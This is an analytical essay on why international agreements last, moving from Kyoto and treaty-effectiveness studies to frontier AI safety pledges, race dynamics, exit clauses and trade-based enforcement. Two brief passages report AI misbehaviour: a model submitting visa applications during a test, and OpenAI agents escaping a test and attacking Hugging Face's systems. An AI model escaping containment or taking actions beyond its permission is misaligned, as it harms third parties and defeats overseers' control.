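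Patent counts cannot show how much the treaty mattered compared with the national laws that firms expected anyway. Still, the timing is evidence against the claim that governments merely agreed to limits that firms had already invented the means to meet. In Dugoua's interpretation, a modest but binding first limit made firms innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next limit enough for governments to agree to it. Game theorists usually predict agreements only where costs are low, but on this account the costs were low partly because of the agreement itself.

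A different explanation is that a few states with large markets dictated the terms. This fits the FAA's ratings, the 1987 American and British announcement on bank capital, and the reliance of FATF's lists on dollar payments. It also fits the last column of the first table, since the states that kept their gains were those that others could not easily shut out. It fits less well where weaker states got something they wanted, as developing countries did with the Multilateral Fund.

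Regimes do not usually seem to fall apart when their most powerful member leaves. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, a statistical study of departures between 1815 and 2014, found that a single state's exit generally does not end an organisation, although the risk rises with the share of members leaving. Organisations that lost the dominant power in their region tended to survive, and many of those powers came back, often after reforms. Dominant powers may, however, be more likely to leave in protest when an organisation is sturdy enough to be worth reforming, which could partly explain why these organisations survived.

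Finally, the regimes may have lasted because members tolerated breaches. Members of all five did, and a regime that expelled every offender would soon have had few members. However, tolerance did not save the Washington Naval Treaty. Its effect seems to depend on whether one state's breach gives the others a reason to copy it. Finland would gain nothing by copying Russia and jamming its own pilots, and no government responded to the seizure of leased aircraft by seizing some itself. Tolerance has done the most damage in bank capital, where European banks lose business when American banks escape a rule. The EU has twice postponed its own trading rules for that reason.

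### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of 38 industrialised and formerly communist countries from 2008 to 2012. It had almost no means of enforcing these limits, yet Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that all 36 full participants complied. Only nine emitted more than their limits, and they covered the difference with emission credits, which the treaty allowed.

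Together the countries beat their target by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Most of that was "hot air", the surplus some countries had because their limits were far above anything they were going to emit. Their limits were so high because the treaty measured cuts from around 1990, just before heavy industry collapsed across the former Soviet bloc. Barrett reports that by 2005 emissions were 29 per cent below their starting level in Russia and 55 per cent below in Ukraine, although neither country's limit required a cut. Shishlov and colleagues estimate the hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year and the effect of generous rules on forests and land at another 0.4 billion. On those figures, the two together account for the whole margin.

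The two countries missing from the 36 were the United States, which never ratified the treaty, and Canada. Canada had promised to emit 6 per cent less than in 1990. In 2005 it was 30 per cent above that target, and the government that ratified the treaty had predicted a gap of 45 per cent by 2010. Canada announced on 12 December 2011 that it was leaving the treaty (IISD, 2011).

Canada could have bought credits as other countries did, so lack of means does not explain its decision to leave Kyoto. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that leaving would save 14 billion dollars. Reporters called this sum a penalty, but in his statement, printed in *Canada out of Kyoto* in Maclean's, Kent described it as money that taxpayers would transfer to other countries, so it was apparently the cost of buying credits. Kent also argued that a treaty without limits on the United States and China could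 not work, which was a reasonable objection, but any member could have used it as an excuse to leave.

Barrett had explained three years earlier why nothing would stop a country in Canada's position. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to make up 130 tonnes in the next period, but it also had to agree to its limit for that period. If it would otherwise have accepted 1,000 tonnes, it could hold out for 1,130, and the penalty would only bring it back to 1,000. It could also miss the next target and carry the debt forward again. Nor was the penalty legally binding, because the treaty required an amendment to make it so and members had not adopted one.

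Members could also bar an offender from trading emission permits, which at least did not depend on the offender's cooperation. But a ban would have hurt some of the countries imposing it. Shutting out a large seller would raise the price of permits and hurt buyers, while shutting out a large buyer would lower the price and hurt sellers. By contrast, Barrett reckons that when the EU threatens a tariff over a trade dispute, the harm falls only on the target.

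A trade ban like the Montreal Protocol's would have met the same difficulty as the plan to ban circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, because identical products can be made in different ways. Two identical steel beams from the same country may have caused very different emissions, depending on how the mill got its electricity. Barrett proposed separate agreements that members could enforce one by one. Aluminium was the leading candidate for such an agreement because 12 countries made 82 per cent of it and the industry used just two smelting methods.

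Barrett's most useful warning is that negotiators who fix one weakness in a treaty can make another worse. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on more generous credit for their forests before they would ratify. Members kept up participation by accepting smaller cuts in emissions. Tougher penalties could have had a similar effect, since governments that expect punishment will ask for easier limits.

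### What the statistics show

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health and law at York University in Toronto, led the broadest attempt so far to measure whether treaties work, published in August 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to his short account, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders), the ten-year project searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. The team pooled the 82 higher-quality studies.

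Those studies measured things as different as child labour, trade and air pollution. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty). If one study finds that a treaty cut emissions by 6 per cent with a standard error of 3, and another finds that a treaty raised trade by 20 per cent with a standard error of 10, both have a Z-statistic of 2. The statistic therefore shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is.

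Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that, of six policy areas, only trade and finance showed consistent progress towards the treaties' aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The finding on enforcement agrees with the jamming cases but fits CFC-11 less well, where measurement and embarrassment were apparently enough.

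The team had said in advance that it would compare policy areas and enforcement mechanisms, in a published protocol called *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. That makes it less likely that the researchers went looking for a striking result. The evidence on enforcement is nonetheless thin. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports how many treaties in the study had an enforcement mechanism:

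| Policy area | Treaties evaluated | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, the finding comes from comparing two environmental treaties that had enforcement mechanisms with 31 treaties that had none, most of them on quite different subjects. Since 11 of the 20 trade and finance treaties also had no enforcement mechanism, something else must help explain why that group did well.

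Barrett offers a likely reason. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a member that breaks its promise to another can lose that country's concessions, but nobody can withhold a stable climate from one offender. Trade treaties may also require things that members want anyway. *Does the WTO promote trade?*, which pooled 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, found that the World Trade Organization raises trade on average, but exporters everywhere were already pressing for more trade.

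The study also says little about bank capital or money laundering, because it covers only treaties.

### The agreements that did not last

Features that the five surviving regimes share may have nothing to do with their survival. Suppose governments make 50 agreements, of which 20 last and 30 fail. If 16 of the survivors and 24 of the failures held yearly meetings, the share is 80 per cent in both groups, so the meetings don't explain why some agreements lasted. Someone who studied only the survivors could still conclude that they do. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested three respected studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to their outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

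Of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 had closed by 2015. Technical and scientific bodies closed less often than others, so the ITU and ICAO may have lasted partly because of their subject rather than their rules.

States also choose which agreements to join. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) examined an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Governments that accepted the rule mostly followed it, but they may have accepted it because they already planned to behave that way. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disputed von Stein's results but agreed that this problem is real. They argued that a treaty can both attract willing states and make them more likely to comply.

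The best protection against both kinds of bias is to follow the same countries or the same problem as the rules change. Mexico's aviation oversight improved after the United States downgraded its safety rating, slipped once the rating was restored, and improved again after the next downgrade. Mexico belonged to the Chicago Convention throughout, so its willingness to join cannot explain these changes.

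Oil pollution at sea allows a comparison over a longer period. Barrett recounts that governments reached an agreement in 1926 that nobody signed and another in 1935 that never took effect. Captains ignored the limits set in 1954, and amendments in 1962 and 1969 made little difference. The tanker design rules that finally worked, in force from 1983, dealt with the same pollution and the same shipping industry.

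### Conditions to check in a new case

In every lasting breach in the first table, either the offender needed nothing that others could withhold, or the others would have lost too much by punishing it. That pattern, together with the failures of Kyoto and the early oil treaties, suggests seven conditions that people could check before they know whether a new agreement will last.

1. Others can detect a breach without the offender's help and before its gains are secure. To check, estimate the time from the start of a breach to public evidence of it, and find out who supplies the evidence. Air samples exposed CFC-11 production after about five years. Basel's reviewers rely on figures from the authorities under review.

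2. The offender would lose more abroad than it gains by the breach. The test is how much of the industry's income comes from countries that would apply the penalty. For the largest economies, only a market of comparable size has been enough.

3. Punishing costs the punisher little. Look for firms in the punishing country that would lobby for the penalty, and compare them with those that would lobby against it.

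4. The penalty does not need the offender's consent. Kyoto failed here because an offender could bargain over its next limit, or leave. Check what a country would still lose after withdrawing.

5. The standard exists before the dispute, and someone without a commercial stake judges whether a country meets it. The judge should also say how the country can regain its standing, as the FAA did for Mexico and the White House did not for Canada.

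6. Any country that the agreement cannot do without is better off inside it, if necessary because others pay. The payments should depend on results and stop when compliance does. This needs a separate estimate for each major producer, since an average would have hidden China and India.

7. One member's breach does not make cheating more attractive to the rest. Ask whether a firm that keeps the rule loses customers to one that breaks it. Where it does, as in banking, the other conditions have to be met much more strictly, because each breach that goes unpunished weakens the next government's reason to comply.

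## Frontier AI safety commitments and the reasons to break them

The companies that build frontier AI have signed four main sets of safety promises since 2023, none of which includes a penalty for breaking it.

| When | Agreement | Who signed | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to July 2024 | White House voluntary commitments | 16 companies | Test models, protect them from theft, report on safety |
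| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Set risk limits and withhold any model that cannot stay within them |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 6 companies | Internal controls, outside auditors, board oversight |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Declaration | 9 governments and 9 companies | Common tests, outside evaluation, incident reports |

### What the signatories promised

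The Seoul commitments are the only ones that clearly require a company to hold a model back. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three Chinese firms, agreed to define the point at which a model's risks become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below that point, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Each company chooses its own limit and publishes it in a safety framework.

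The White House Accord is mostly about oversight. President Trump, who uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which some reports list as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

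Trump called the Accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the first deadline, 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

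The company also chooses its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep the company happy. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

American officials have some power over the companies, including the power to stop a model, but they have not tied it to the companies' promises. In June, Trump created a voluntary review of new models that gave officials no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet that month the Commerce Department used an export-control order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. In October, the government's AI task force told companies to report rogue behaviour by their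 models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force acted because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone as signatories. The companies that signed are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Neither the United States nor China signed, and only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Declaration.

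The Paris signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and improve incident reporting. Developers promised to install mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training, but did not say what would trigger a shutdown. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a joint body for incidents would help. Both 2026 agreements are shallower, in Downs and colleagues' sense, than the Seoul commitments on the promise that would cost companies most.

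### What governments want

France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI on 23 September 2026, six days before Trump signed the Accord. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for common standards and a system for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to verify one another's commitments.

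The United States rejected new international bodies. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or to "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques that force other countries to take sides, and urged governments to promote open-source models. Britain, which will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, wants a single set of global standards.

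Neither the United States nor China refused every rule. The United States prefers to deal with its own companies at home, and China objected mainly to rules written by an American-led group. China's preference for open models would still make a strict agreement harder to write. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it cannot shut down the copies that other people hold, so a promise to withdraw a dangerous model would have little effect.

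### Whether companies kept earlier promises

The fullest test of the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and answers them for all 16 companies using what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

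The method probably understates what companies did. They had promised to publish only some of this information, and a company has good reason to keep its security measures secret. Some of the low scorers also build few models of their own. But a company could also get a high score for things it was already doing in 2023. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the public record does not show whether the commitments changed anyone's conduct.

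By late 2025, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese firms, had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the other 12 against 65 weighted criteria that drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks scored low, which may be natural in such a young field. A more serious problem for compliance is that many were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its word.

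The most recent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling systems that could endanger humanity.

| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety | Signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ | Accord and Paris |
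| OpenAI | C | B− | D+ | Accord and Paris |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | D | Accord |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F | Accord |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | Neither |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F | Neither |
| xAI | F | D | F | Accord |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | Neither |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | Paris |

The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023, and its reviewers could weight the evidence as they saw fit, so the letter grades are informed opinion. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These changes are easier to check than the grades because companies publish their frameworks.

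Companies have done better at publishing information than at doing anything that might slow them down, much as many governments have passed aviation and money-laundering laws and then neglected to enforce them. The Accord may still change something at xAI. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and the company is supposed to have one by the end of December.

### Cheap promises and expensive ones

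| Promise | What a company gains by breaking it |
|---|---|
| Use common test methods | Almost nothing, once others use them |
| Use a common definition and form for incident reports | Almost nothing |
| Report its own incidents | Less bad publicity and fewer lawsuits |
| Set up internal teams and board committees | Small savings |
| Submit to outside audits | No embarrassing findings |
| Delay, limit or withhold a model | Months of sales and a better place in the race |

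The first two are coordination problems. When developers use the same tests, customers and regulators can compare their models, and developers need not repeat the tests for each country. Companies may disagree about which tests to use, since each will favour those on which its own models do well, but once they have agreed on a method, none gains by secretly using another.

Agreeing on a standard form for incident reports is a coordination problem, but companies also have a reason not to file the reports. Each benefits from reading about its rivals' accidents and would rather not publish its own. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now faces a class-action suit over the incident. A developer can avoid such a suit by keeping quiet about an accident that nobody outside the company has noticed.

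Companies deciding whether to delay or limit a model face the same kind of cooperation problem as the fishing states did. The problem is severe because a company that waits loses customers to one that does not.

### Who would gain by breaking a limit

Suppose releasing a model before it is safe would earn a company an extra 2 billion dollars, with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that costs the world 1 trillion. The expected harm is 10 billion, five times the gain. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so if it is worth 100 billion, its own expected loss is 1 billion and the release is profitable. A bank with little capital passes on its losses to others in the same way.

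Lawsuits and public opinion give companies reasons to keep their commitments. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be good. But lawsuits come after the damage, and customers who worry about AI may still buy the best model.

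Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause in frontier AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three companies would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None has offered to go first or defined what would start or end the pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a race among companies that want to slow down, or claim to, but cannot because the others would overtake them.

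If AI companies are sincere when they say they would pause if their rivals did, a joint pause is a coordination problem, and reliable verification might be enough to bring it about. But a company that intended to cheat would say the same thing, since it would gain most if everyone else stopped. The statements therefore don't show whether the companies would comply or cheat once a pause began. Letting inspectors in before its rivals did would be better evidence that a company intended to comply. Such a company would risk fairly little by doing so, apart from its trade secrets.

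The leading state faces a different calculation. Finke takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. An American company that delayed a model by three months would fall behind its American rivals long before any Chinese firm caught up. If the US government imposed the same delay on all American companies, the country would still be about four months ahead. Washington can therefore be more cautious than any single company. But it has less reason to accept an international limit, which could end its lead and would expose its most advanced work to inspectors. Krasner's observation that strong states accept few rules where they can act alone fits what Kratsios told the Security Council.

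A state seven months behind would care most about the form of the limit. If everyone stopped where they stood, China would stay in second place. If states agreed on a maximum size for models, Chinese firms could catch up while American ones waited at the limit. The two governments would thus have to bargain over the form before they could worry about enforcing it. They would also have to agree on a number. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposed treaties and found that most would regulate models by the computing power used to train them. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ operations to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. (The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵.)

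The follower is also strongly tempted to cheat. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies secretly continued at their usual pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in seven months and be seven months ahead after fourteen. American officials can work this out too, which makes them reluctant to stop.

### A short lead and fast progress

In the fishing example, keeping the agreement pays when

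δᵏ > (T − R) / (T − P),

where k is the number of years before the others respond. The right-hand side is 0.5, or 0.8 if a cheat's early lead lasts.

Fast progress makes the left-hand side smaller. Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance each year that a breakthrough will make the agreement irrelevant, and expects to do equally well in that case whether or not it cheated. A payoff next year that it would otherwise value at 0.9 is then worth 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The government would still comply if it expected the others to respond to cheating within the time shown in the table.

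| | Cheat's lead disappears | Cheat's lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress (δ = 0.9) | 6 years 7 months | 2 years 1 month |
| Fast progress (δ = 0.63) | 18 months | Just under 6 months |

Scientists took about five years to publish evidence of the illegal CFC-11 production. A delay that long would have been tolerable only in the top left cell. The assumption about breakthroughs is also generous, because a state that cheats is more likely to make the breakthrough.

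The result changes a great deal if governments think the race itself is dangerous. Suppose both expect to lose 5 a year in an unrestricted race rather than gain anything. The right-hand side falls to 2/10, and even with fast progress a government would comply as long as it expected its cheating to be exposed within about three and a half years. This may be why Finke assumes that governments willing to sign such an agreement would already fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Without that fear, it is hard to see why the leading state would sign.

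Retaliation is also a more credible threat in an AI agreement than in a fishing agreement. A state that retaliates by overfishing hurts itself, while one that retaliates by resuming AI development may be doing what it wanted to do anyway. This also gives each side a motive to accuse the other on thin evidence.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law is an obstacle for American companies that want to slow down together, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back a product. The race seems to call for companies to promise to wait if their rivals do, and a court could treat that promise as such an agreement.

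A pledge that each company makes alone is legally safer than a joint one, but four companies have weakened theirs. Meetings about test methods probably carry less legal risk, because a common test does not reduce what anyone sells.

Governments could avoid the problem by setting the limit themselves. The Montreal Protocol bound the US and British governments, which then bound DuPont and ICI, so the two companies did not need to agree with each other to stop making CFCs.

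### Leaving an agreement

A company can rewrite its own safety framework at any time without notice, whereas states usually have to wait before they can leave a treaty. Finke compared the exit clauses of past treaties and found notice periods of three months in New START (the last nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow), one year in the Paris climate agreement and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty. None of the treaties Finke compared specifies conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose.

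Finke imagines an agreement among NATO's members and China that caps the computing power used to train a model. It would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier with four months' notice.

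The four-month notice period is meant to give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, roughly 28 per cent had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause at all, partly because of the Washington Naval Treaty's relative success. Calling that treaty a relative success is generous, because its members cheated on ship sizes and Japan eventually left.

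A short notice period may tempt fewer members to leave than it seems to, an advantage that Finke does not discuss. A state that announces its departure gives its rivals four months to prepare, so it gains little over them, and much less than it would by cheating in secret. This argument assumes that members cannot prepare to leave in secret. But Finke's cap limits training but not the construction of data centres, so a government could fill a data centre with chips for running existing models, give notice, and start a huge training run on the day the notice expired.

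The fixed term creates another difficulty. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse would spend its last years preparing to race. The fishing model gives a similar result. If both states know which year is the last, both will overfish in it, because neither can be punished afterward. Since they will cheat in the last year anyway, they have no reason to hold back in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. A real chance of renewal weakens this logic, so compliance depends heavily on whether governments believe the agreement will continue.

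Finke assumes that a state breaking the cap would lose little beyond its reputation. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol at about that price.

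## Market access and mutual recognition for frontier AI

Canada faced few consequences for leaving the Kyoto Protocol because no other country closed its market to Canada in response. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an agreement under which a country that failed to supervise its AI companies would lose trade. The paper modelled this agreement on the regimes for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

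### How the proposal would work

A group of states would found an International AI Organization, which would certify governments rather than companies or models. It would cover only civilian AI.

1. The organisation writes minimum standards with national regulators. In the example that Trager and colleagues give, each state would have to license training runs above a set amount of computing power (perhaps 10²⁴ operations), the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed firm.
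2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies. A small state could ask the organisation to inspect firms for it, but would have to punish offenders itself.
3. The organisation examines the state's laws and its capacity to enforce them, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states refuse AI products if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified state. They may also withhold chips and other inputs from uncertified states.
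5. After some time, a state has to write these trade limits into its own law to keep its certificate.

The last step is the most original. Governments usually have to decide to punish an offender, and each would rather leave that to the others. Under this scheme, the law would already close the market to the offender, and a government that wanted to spare it would have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one large market left, others might drop the requirement or leave too.

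The proposal would certify states partly to protect trade secrets. Foreign inspectors who examined a leading developer closely enough to judge its safety might learn how it builds its models. Only the developer's own government would inspect it that closely, so other countries would have to trust that government's supervision.

Neither the United States nor the European Union would earn a certificate today under the example standards, because neither licenses AI models. China comes closest because its companies must register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security assessment before launch, although much of that assessment concerns political content.

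### What comes from aviation and from money laundering

A frontier AI regime could combine audits of governments, like ICAO's, with market restrictions, like those tied to the FAA's ratings and the EU's list of banned airlines. That combination worked on Mexico, whose airlines needed American routes. Aviation audits can gradually go out of date without much harm, and ICAO may not revisit a country for ten years. But a government in a fast AI race might cheat unless it expected others to respond within eighteen months, so an AI certificate would need almost constant renewal.

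The penalty would also be much heavier than the one that worked on Mexico, whose airlines kept their existing American flights. The AI scheme would ban all AI products from an uncertified country, which would hurt the importing country's own customers more and make its government more reluctant to act. Automatic enforcement is meant to overcome that reluctance, but it hasn't been tested in aviation, where the FAA and the EU each decide for themselves whether to impose restrictions. Trager and colleagues cite parts of maritime regulation where a similar requirement has worked.

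The proposed AI certification scheme borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) the idea of judging results as well as laws. Meeting that standard is hard, and far more countries assessed by FATF have satisfactory laws than enforce them well. FATF also has an advantage that the AI scheme would lack, because a bank usually saves money by dropping a customer in a grey-listed country and doesn't have to be forced. A company that gives up a cheap AI service from an uncertified country loses money, so it has a reason to hide that it still uses the service.

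Politics could also distort decisions about which states get certificates. FATF has not blacklisted Russia over the war in Ukraine, and it could not do so without the agreement of members that trade with Russia. The great powers mostly wanted the same things from aviation rules, as Trager and colleagues note, but they disagree about AI. To keep the leading AI states in the organisation, the proposal suggests reserving board seats for them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for advanced nuclear states. The organisation would then have to refuse certificates to its own board members if they broke the rules.

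Trager and colleagues cite the treaty study led by Hoffman as evidence that trade penalties work. Outside trade and finance, that finding is based on two environmental treaties.

### The European Union's market

The EU already makes access to its market depend on AI safety rules. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the company must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

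A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer. Companies that did not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes, fine offenders and have models withdrawn, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business daily Yicai. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

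The threat of withdrawal from the EU market probably matters more than the fine. The company in the earlier example would earn an extra 2 billion dollars by releasing a model before it was safe. If its turnover is 50 billion, the largest possible fine is 1.5 billion, so it would still profit from the early release. If a fifth of its sales are in the EU, they bring in 10 billion a year, and losing them for three months would cost 2.5 billion, more than the early release would earn.

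So far, the EU has enforced the AI Act by asking companies for information. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). One member of the European Parliament had complained that the EU learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. Campaign groups and researchers have since urged EU leaders to use all the EU's powers, including fines and withdrawal. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

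Withdrawing a leading American model would be expensive for Europe. Some customers would move to Mistral, but most would probably choose another American model, whereas American airlines took the passengers when the FAA froze Mexico's routes. European companies that had built products on the withdrawn model would have to rebuild them while their competitors abroad carried on. The Commission is therefore likely to try every milder measure first.

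### Chips

The United States has a different kind of leverage because American companies design most of the chips used to train frontier models. It has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule under which close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits, and rivals could buy almost nothing. No government has come closer to the export half of the proposal, but the rule treated countries mostly according to their relations with Washington. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

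The US government then began to charge for permission to export chips. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of its revenue from a weaker chip, the H20, in return for permission to sell it in China. In December, President Trump offered to allow sales of a stronger chip for 25 per cent. Other governments therefore have less reason to believe that Washington would withhold chips until a country met a safety standard.

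American chipmakers bear much of the cost of these controls. Nvidia took a charge of 4.5 billion dollars in the spring of 2025, when the government stopped sales of the H20. It has lobbied against the restrictions, whereas American airlines had no reason to oppose the freeze on Mexican routes. Chinese chipmakers gain, because their customers can no longer buy the better foreign product. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led group, argues that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. The group's Chinese members have an interest in that conclusion. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be without the controls, so the size of their effect is uncertain.

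The bigger problem for a safety agreement is that Washington already restricts chip sales to China because China is a rival, and China could not end the restrictions by supervising its AI companies well. Trager and colleagues accept that a certificate would probably be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient. Russia's airlines were in a similar position in April 2022, when the FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating although Russian aircraft were already barred from American airspace.

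### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement on AI supply chains, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten governments agreed to cooperate in protecting sensitive technologies, such as chipmaking equipment and materials, and the ports, energy networks and data systems that the industry depends on. They also proposed five working groups.

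The declaration does not require its signatories to withhold anything. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, points out that it contains no common list of controlled technologies and no joint export limits. The first ten signatories did not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, or Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips. The Dutch, German and Swedish governments and the European Commission were due to sign within days, although some EU members feared the American rules were too broad and might limit their freedom to regulate.

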